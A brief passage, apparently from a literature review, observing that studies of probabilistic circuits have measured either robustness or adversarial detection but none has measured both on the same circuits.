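No study appears to have measured both robustness and detection on the same circuits. The PeTeR experiments report likelihoods, and those with neural probabilistic circuits report accuracy. Ventola et al. and Bhumika K et al. measured detection, but neither group trained its circuits to withstand an adversary.
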